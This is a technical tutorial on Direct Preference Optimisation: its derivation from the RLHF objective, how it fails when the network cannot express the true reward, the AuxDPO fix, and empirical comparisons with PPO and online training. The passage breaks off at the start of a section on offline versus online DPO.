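# Direct Preference Optimisation: how it works, how it fails, and how to run it with the TRL library

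## Preference data, reward models and the reinforcement-learning pipeline

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model using examples of which answers people prefer. Each example holds a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the model favour answers like the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the multi-stage procedure behind the first ChatGPT. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), no clearly important model came out of DPO until late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller changes to the model's weights at each step. DPO then spread quickly among teams that release their models openly.

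DPO solves the same optimisation problem as RLHF without a separate reward model. Its terminology and its main setting, beta, come from RLHF and are easiest to learn there.

### The probability of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, the software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. The same probabilities also apply to a finished answer that somebody else wrote: multiply together the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward for a computer, so in practice the software adds logarithms. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens,

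$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, written π, and is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of about −2.41. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be above zero, so long answers nearly always have lower log-probabilities than short ones. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each add up to about −139. Raw log-probability is therefore a poor guide to quality, and preference training instead uses how much an answer's log-probability has changed since training began.

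### From examples to comparisons

A model that has only been pre-trained on web text tends to continue a prompt instead of replying to it. Lambert gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may follow with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by training the model to reproduce example answers. Training minimises a loss equal to the negative log-probability of the example answer. Developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss so that the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions.

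SFT requires someone to write the answers, and its loss includes only answers to imitate, none to avoid. The model also learns human faults along with human skill. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject.

Comparisons avoid some of these problems. Lambert argues that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer (the better one) and a rejected answer (the worse one). These labels are relative, so a pair can be useful even if both answers are wrong or both are good. They also leave out how strong the preference was. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point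 scale, but the training used only which answer had won, so a narrow preference counted as much as an overwhelming one.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some rule that connects them to a notion of quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward *r*, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

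$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the first answer has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) is about 0.73, so judges should pick the first answer about 73 times in 100. That figure is 50 with no gap, 88 with a gap of 2, and 95 with a gap of 3.

Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the difference between them. So we can use comparisons to estimate the difference between the rewards of two answers to a prompt, but not the absolute value of either. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

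The model is a simplification, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, lists two ways it fails. First, people's preferences sometimes run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because different qualities decide different comparisons. Second, annotators differ from one another. If 73% of them always prefer the short answer and 27% always prefer the long one, the fitted gap is 1, the same as if every annotator chose the short answer 73% of the time. No number of pairs on that prompt would separate the two cases. This hardly matters for somebody training a model towards a single house style, but it matters more for a company that pools the judgements of many strangers. Lambert still finds the model a useful approximation that often works well.

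### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a separate network that learns to predict *r* from preference pairs. Developers often start from the model that SFT produced and add a small layer that gives one number for the prompt and answer together, usually taken at the last token. Training then looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. With *y<sub>c</sub>* for the chosen answer and *y<sub>r</sub>* for the rejected one, that means making this loss small:

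$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. The gradient shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the network ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The DPO loss has the same form. Lambert reports that reward models are usually trained for a single pass through the data because they overfit easily.

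The reward model is trained on pairs of answers. Once trained, it scores each answer independently, so it can evaluate answers during reinforcement learning (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*).

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, became the standard recipe. OpenAI first ran SFT on about 10,000 examples, by Lambert's estimate, mostly written by people. It then collected comparisons between answers and trained a reward model on 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the language model wrote its own answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

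That last stage has a precise objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, a frozen copy of the starting model (here, the model after SFT). The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. We can estimate it by averaging log π(*y*|*x*) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) over answers that the policy has generated. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

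Beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a higher beta keeps the policy closer to that model. Suppose a typical answer from the reference model has a reward of 0, and the policy finds an answer with a reward of 2. The policy gives this answer a log-probability of −40 and the reference model gives it −45, a difference of 5. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, leaving a net reward of 1.5. With a beta of 0.5, the penalty is 2.5, leaving a net reward of −0.5, and the policy would do better to stay closer to the reference model.

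The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It was trained on answers of a certain kind, and its scores become unreliable as the policy's answers move away from them. Without the penalty, the policy would eventually produce text that the reward model rates highly but people do not. This is called over-optimisation, where further training improves the training objective but makes the model worse by human judgement. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

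Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because drawing a token is a discrete choice and no gradient passes through it. The usual tool was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. For each batch of prompts, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the software subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, estimates at every token how much reward to expect from that point on. The update makes tokens more probable if the outcome beats this estimate and less probable if it falls short. PPO also limits each change by ignoring a token once its probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, say 20%, from its value when the policy wrote the batch. This limit is relative to the policy that wrote the batch, which changes during training, whereas the KL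 penalty is relative to the reference model, which stays fixed.

### The cost in memory and time

Xiao and Zhu count four models in this set-up: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. If each has seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights take 14 gigabytes per model, or 56 in all. Training the policy and the value model takes additional memory for gradients and the optimiser's running statistics.

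LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory needed for gradients and optimiser state because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, for example, holds about 16.8 million numbers. Its adapter could be two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product the software adds to the original. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the full matrix. LoRA also reduces memory use in preference training because switching the adapter off restores the starting model, so one copy of the large weights can serve as both policy and reference model.

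Adapters do little to reduce sampling time. A model can compute the log-probability of an existing answer in one pass because it can process all the tokens in parallel. Writing an answer requires a pass for each new token, since each depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes in sequence. Training then changes the policy, so the old answers go out of date and the system has to write new ones. The problem is worst for reasoning models, which may write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer. Lambert describes how most of the hardware can sit idle while one long answer in a batch finishes. Large systems therefore run generation and learning on separate processors and train on answers from slightly outdated weights.

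Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the value model by comparing each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. In mathematics and programming, developers often also replace the reward model with an automatic checker that compares a result with the known solution or runs tests on the code. The policy still has to generate several answers to each prompt during training.

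Hugging Face's TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) library implements more than 75 training methods, including SFT, PPO, GRPO and DPO, according to the company's *TRL v1.0* (2026).

### Offline, semi-online and online training

These methods differ in where their training answers come from and when. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected before the run. Online training samples answers from the current policy at each step, as PPO and GRPO do. Semi-online training refreshes the answers from time to time. In one version, which Raheja and Pochhi call iterative DPO, the current policy generates new answers, these become new preference pairs, a round of DPO follows, and the cycle repeats.

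Standard DPO is offline, meaning the policy generates no answers during training. The answers in the preference data may come from the model about to be trained, from a stronger model or from people. Practitioners often call data "on-policy" when it comes from the model being trained or a closely related model. Lambert notes that this is looser than the strict sense in reinforcement learning, where the answers must come from the latest version of the policy. A DPO run can therefore use on-policy data in the loose sense and still be offline.

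## How DPO turns the reinforcement-learning objective into a loss on pairs

RLHF first estimates a reward function and then searches for the policy that does best under it. For this objective the search is unnecessary in theory, because a formula gives the best policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues invert the formula to find the reward function for which a given policy would be the best one. The loss normally used to train a reward model can then train the policy itself.

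### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt *x* and a fixed reward function *r*. With the KL divergence written out as an average over the policy's answers, the RLHF objective for that prompt is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation with the same solution. Since *r*/β is the logarithm of exp(*r*/β), it can move inside the fraction:

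$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. But the denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all possible answers need not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, *Z*(*x*), fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

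The quantity to minimise is now

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

The sum *Z*(*x*), called the partition function, depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on π, so the policy affects only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

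The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/β), then divides by the total, *Z*, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1. With a β of 1, the second answer's weight grows from 0.2 to 0.54, *Z* is 1.34, and the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. With a β of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65. With a β of 0.1, the second answer's probability is above 0.999.

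The derivation assumes that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Language models normally do, though the probability may be tiny. The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, since otherwise it may be unable to equal π\*. No real language model meets this second condition exactly.

We can't use the formula to compute π\* directly in practice, because *Z* is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> answers of exactly 100 tokens.

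### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π\* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

This step is algebra and requires no new assumptions. In the two-answer example with a beta of 1, the log-ratios are −0.295 and 0.705, and log *Z* is 0.295. Adding log *Z* to each log-ratio recovers the rewards of 0 and 1.

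*Z* is still in the equation and still impossible to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so they share the same *Z*, and it cancels:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

In the example, 0.705 minus −0.295 is 1, which is the true difference in reward, and the calculation did not need *Z*.

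*Z* cancels only if preferences follow a model in which only reward differences matter and both answers belong to the same prompt, because *Z* depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of more than two answers, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, and *Z* cancels in that version too.

### The loss

The last step replaces the unknown π\* with the policy being trained, π<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for its weights. This gives the DPO loss:

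$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the network's score replaced by

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if the policy's probability is lower. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, so the loss on a pair is −log σ(margin).

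This step assumes that the comparisons cover enough prompts and answers to determine the policy, and that training gets close to the minimum of the loss. Computing the loss for each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model, followed by subtraction and one logarithm.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has moved the log-probabilities of a pair as follows.

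| | Reference model | Trained policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −40 | −37 | +3 | 0.3 |
| Rejected answer | −42 | −54 | −12 | −1.2 |

The margin is 0.3 − (−1.2) = 1.5, so the loss is −log σ(1.5), or 0.20. Before training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was log 2, or 0.69, as it is for every pair at the start. Training raised the policy's implied probability that a judge would pick the chosen answer from 50% to 82%.

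Four-fifths of this margin comes from the fall in the rejected answer's log-probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so log-probabilities of −43 and −60 would also give 0.20, even though the chosen answer would have become less likely.

Beta controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, even though the loss has no separate KL penalty. It does this by setting how much the log-probabilities must change to express a given preference. If judges pick one answer 73% of the time, the correct margin is 1. With a beta of 0.1, that answer's log-probability must rise by 10 relative to the other's to produce this margin. With a beta of 0.5, a relative rise of 2 is enough, so the policy stays closer to the reference model.

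This argument depends on the data containing some disagreement. If a pair appears once, with one label, the loss on it keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. In practice, the learning rate and the length of training also limit how far the policy moves.

### What a training step does

The derivative of −log σ(*m*) with respect to the margin *m* is −σ(−*m*). For one pair, the gradient of the loss is therefore

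$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_c - \nabla_\theta \ell_r\big], \qquad \ell_c = \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x), \quad \ell_r = \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x).$$

Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The first term in the brackets is the term SFT would use if the chosen answer were its example. The second is the same term for the rejected answer, with the sign reversed. A DPO step therefore combines an SFT step towards the chosen answer with an SFT step away from the rejected one, both scaled by the same number.

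That number is beta times σ(−*m*), where σ(−*m*) is the probability that the policy currently implies for the wrong choice. In the worked pair, σ(−*m*) starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.18 once the margin reaches 1.5, so the pair has much less influence on later updates. For a pair with a margin of −1.5, σ(−*m*) is 0.82, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence, as they do with a reward model.

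Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a model repeat the same word. A log-probability has no lower limit, so unweighted updates can lower the rejected answer's log-probability indefinitely. A drawback of the weight is that a pair with its labels swapped by mistake will often have a negative margin, so it gets a large weight, just as a real error by the policy does.

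### The equivalence theorem

DPO can learn only rewards of the form β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), but Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one of this form. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences under the Bradley-Terry model. They also have the same best policy under the RLHF objective, because the difference cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

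By the theorem, if beta is above zero and the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, every class of equivalent reward functions contains one that can be written as β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) for some policy π. A further result shows that there is exactly one. The proof of the theorem is to subtract β log *Z*(*x*), which depends only on the prompt, from any reward function in the class. In the two-answer example, this changes the rewards of 0 and 1 to −0.295 and 0.705, which are the implicit rewards of the best policy.

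DPO and RLHF therefore arrive at the same policy if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, data is unlimited and the policy can be any distribution. The last condition may not hold for a particular neural network. The theorem's phrase "for some policy π" guarantees that a suitable distribution exists, but the network may have no weights that produce it.

### When the network cannot express the true reward

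There are far more combinations of prompts and answers than there are weights in a model with eight billion of them. Changing a weight to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. The network can therefore represent only a small subset of all possible reward functions as implicit rewards, and the true reward usually lies outside that subset.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. With unlimited data, it finds

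$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big).$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of implicit rewards that the network can produce, *p*\* is the true chance of a judge preferring *y* to *y*′, *p<sub>r</sub>* is the chance implied by the reward *r*, and *n* is the number of times the data compares the two answers. DPO projects the true reward onto 𝓡, choosing the reward whose predictions are closest to people's actual preferences, with each pair of answers weighted in proportion to how often it appears. The counts make no difference if the true reward is in 𝓡, because every mismatch can then be zero. Otherwise some mismatch remains, and the best fit depends on the counts.

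Gopalan and colleagues construct a small example in which the compromise makes the model worse. One prompt has three possible answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so answer 2 is best. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to *e*<sup>θ</sup>, *e*<sup>−θ</sup> and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely, and lowering θ does the reverse.

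The true reward of answer 1 is 1 point above that of answer 3. The policy's implicit reward for answer 1 minus its implicit reward for answer 3 is βθ, so matching the true gap requires βθ = 1. The true reward of answer 2 is 2 points above that of answer 3, but the implicit gap between them is −βθ. Matching that true gap requires βθ = −2, so no value of θ matches both gaps.

Suppose that most of the data compares answers 1 and 3. To fit those comparisons, DPO makes θ positive. With a beta of 1 and ten times as many comparisons of answers 1 and 3 as of each other pair, the loss is lowest at θ = 0.40. The probability of answer 1, the second best, rises to 0.47, while that of answer 2, the best, falls to 0.21, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.90. Equal numbers of all three comparisons would give θ = −0.43 and an average reward of 2.17.

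The average reward falls here even though the data is unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the starting model gives every answer a reasonable probability, and the optimiser finds the true minimum of the loss. These conditions rule out the usual explanations for a bad training run. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward in this way. The KL penalty is zero at the starting policy, so training would change the policy only if the gain in reward were at least as large as the penalty.

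The example is extreme, since a real model has billions of parameters and can usually raise the probability of two good answers together. But real preference data is also unbalanced, with most answers appearing in only one pair and nearly all possible comparisons missing.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate adjustable number, δ, to the implicit reward of each training answer inside the loss. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would have 20,000 of these numbers. They account for the part of the true reward that the network cannot represent.

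Without some restriction, the extra numbers could fit all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only corrections that would not affect a small step of reinforcement learning from the starting model. For one prompt, the condition is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = 0.$$

The practical version replaces this strict condition with a penalty estimated from the training pairs. For large models, the software computes the penalty for each batch.

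In the three-answer example, the gradients at the starting point are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires answers 1 and 2 to have the same correction. Setting βθ to −0.5 and the corrections to 1.5, 1.5 and 0 reproduces all the true reward differences exactly, so the result no longer depends on which comparisons are most common. The table shows the results for β = 1, along with the policy that reinforcement learning would reach using the true rewards.

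| | θ | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparing 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal comparisons | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| Reinforcement learning | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

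AuxDPO moves the policy in the right direction but only half as far as reinforcement learning would, because its derivation assumes that the implicit rewards change linearly with the weights. This approximation is accurate only near the starting model. A large beta keeps the policy in that region. With a beta of 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and reinforcement learning gives −0.053.

Practical settings can be far from that region. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default, at which a reward gap of 1 corresponds to multiplying the ratio between two answers' probabilities by about 22,000. The projection result holds for any beta, so DPO is sensitive to the mix of comparisons even where the approximation fails. However, the guarantee that AuxDPO reaches nearly the same policy as RLHF depends on the approximation.

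The case for AuxDPO at ordinary settings is therefore mostly experimental. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% on held-out questions and AuxDPO scored 52.0%. AuxDPO's advantage was larger when the test differed from the training data.

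They also measured how often models scored the better answer higher on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, training on UltraFeedback with DPO reduced this accuracy by 8.2% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18.4%. But on one test of Llama 3.2 1B, IPO, another variant of DPO, did slightly better than AuxDPO.

Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO also clearly beat DPO when they trained only a small LoRA adapter in the model's last block. This fits their theory, since a policy with fewer trainable weights can reach fewer distributions. However, they did not measure how far the true reward lay outside each model's range, so some of the gain could have another cause, such as AuxDPO's extra numbers absorbing noise in the labels.

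### When a separate reward model helps

The comparison with RLHF so far has assumed an accurate reward model, but reward models are neural networks with limits of their own. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods under both kinds of limit. Assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, they reach these results:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
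|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | The methods are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The three-answer example belongs in the bottom left. Shi and colleagues show that collecting fresh answers from the policy during training does not always close the gap there. The top right covers training a large policy with a much smaller reward model. InstructGPT, for instance, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Errors in the reward model then carry over into the policy, whereas DPO learns from the comparisons directly.

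With limited data, RLHF can have a further advantage even if both networks are large enough. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with *d* features, of which only *k* affect the reward. A reward model trained to rely on only a few features has an error of roughly *k* log *d* / *n* after *n* comparisons. DPO's error is at least proportional to *d*/*n*, because converting the reward into a policy makes it harder to detect that most features are irrelevant. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, *k* log *d* is about 69, while *d* is 1,000. The result applies to a simple linear model and a reward-learning method designed to exploit this structure, so it does not predict the size of the difference for a language model.

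### Preferences that no reward can express

However large the network is, DPO is also limited by the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score. People's preferences may not fit any set of scores. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from those caused by a small network or too little data.

Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each rate implies a reward gap of 1, so A's reward must be 2 higher than C's, and judges should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons. Rewards can therefore fail to fit even when the majority preferences follow a consistent order, not only when they are circular.

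To measure the mismatch, Wills and colleagues convert each preference into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two choices' probabilities. If scores can explain the preferences, the log-odds for A to B, B to C and C to A must add up to zero. In this example they are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. They define the triangle-curl as the average square of this total over random triples of answers.

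Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest loss a network can reach exceeds the ideal by at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and the other is 1/24 of the triangle-curl, which does not depend on network size. If all the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the excess also has a lower limit proportional to the triangle-curl, so some of it is unavoidable. Switching from DPO to standard RLHF would not remove the problem, because a separate reward model that gives each answer one score cannot represent these preferences exactly either. The proofs cover simple feed-forward networks, and a practical way to estimate the triangle-curl from data is left to future work.

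They also show that a low DPO loss guarantees that, in a high proportion of pairs, training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. The guarantee is loose, because an average loss 0.02 above the ideal still allows this proportion to be 20 percentage points below the best possible. A pair can also count as correct by this measure when the policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −30, and training changes these to −37 and −35. With a beta of 0.1 the margin is 0.8, so the pair counts as correct, but the policy is still about seven times more likely to produce the rejected answer.

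## Deciding between DPO, supervised fine-tuning and online training

The choice of method depends first on the resources a developer has. SFT needs example answers that are good enough to imitate, and DPO needs preference pairs. Online training needs prompts, enough hardware to sample answers throughout the run, and a scorer for those answers. The scorer may be a reward model, an automatic checker or an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares answers).

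A developer with preference pairs can run SFT on the chosen answers alone, run DPO on the pairs, or fit a reward model to the pairs and use it to score answers in online training. The choice depends on whether DPO or online training would improve the model enough over SFT to justify the extra resources.

Online training can take much more computation than SFT. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.) Those figures exclude other costs, such as paying people to compare answers.

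Online training also works only if the model sometimes produces a good answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, gives the example of a model learning to run searches. Before SFT, its queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check in the same way and the reward never changed. Training had no better attempt to reinforce until SFT taught the model to write valid queries.

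### SFT, DPO or both

SFT is the natural choice when a developer can supply the answers they want and the model rarely produces anything like them. DPO is less suited to this case because its loss can fall without the chosen answers becoming more likely.

Preference pairs help when the model already writes passable answers and needs to learn which ones people prefer. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the rejected answers add anything by running SFT on the chosen answers alone. On a summarisation task, this did not significantly improve a model that had already been through SFT, whereas DPO clearly did.

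Many projects need both SFT and DPO, with SFT first. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The starting model had been trained on a general set of instructions, and its answers differed from those in the preference data. After DPO alone, only 55.4% of its answers were safe. Running SFT on safe answers from the preference data before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%.

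### Early comparisons with PPO

In 2023, tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters favoured DPO. In one test, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, scoring positive reviews higher. The researchers made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores, so errors in a learned reward model could not explain PPO's weaker result.

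The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared its summaries of Reddit posts with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

Xu and colleagues later showed how much such results depend on tuning PPO. They trained a 34-billion-parameter code model on APPS, a set of programming problems. After SFT it solved 38.6% of the introductory problems, and a baseline version of PPO reduced that to 18.0%. PPO reached 44.4% when they normalised the advantages (how much better or worse each outcome was than expected), used larger batches and slowly updated the reference model during training.

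With these changes, PPO beat DPO in dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The difference was much larger on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. The model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten for the final test. It solved 15.2% of problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO, but none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless code. DPO's pairs came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, not from the model itself. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%.

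Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a far smaller difference in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model, on five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was about 3 points ahead in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 behind in truthfulness. PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but nearly all of that lead came from one dataset, and PPO was slightly behind on three of the other four.

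The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, against 56.8 for the starting model. The worst dataset lowered the average by over 5 points, several times what switching from DPO to PPO gained. None of the datasets improved factual knowledge much, with scores staying between 54.7 and 55.7, so preference pairs are a poor way to teach a model new facts.

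### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

PPO and DPO differ in their loss and in where their training answers come from, so these comparisons could not show which difference mattered. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by keeping the DPO loss and changing how often the training answers were refreshed.

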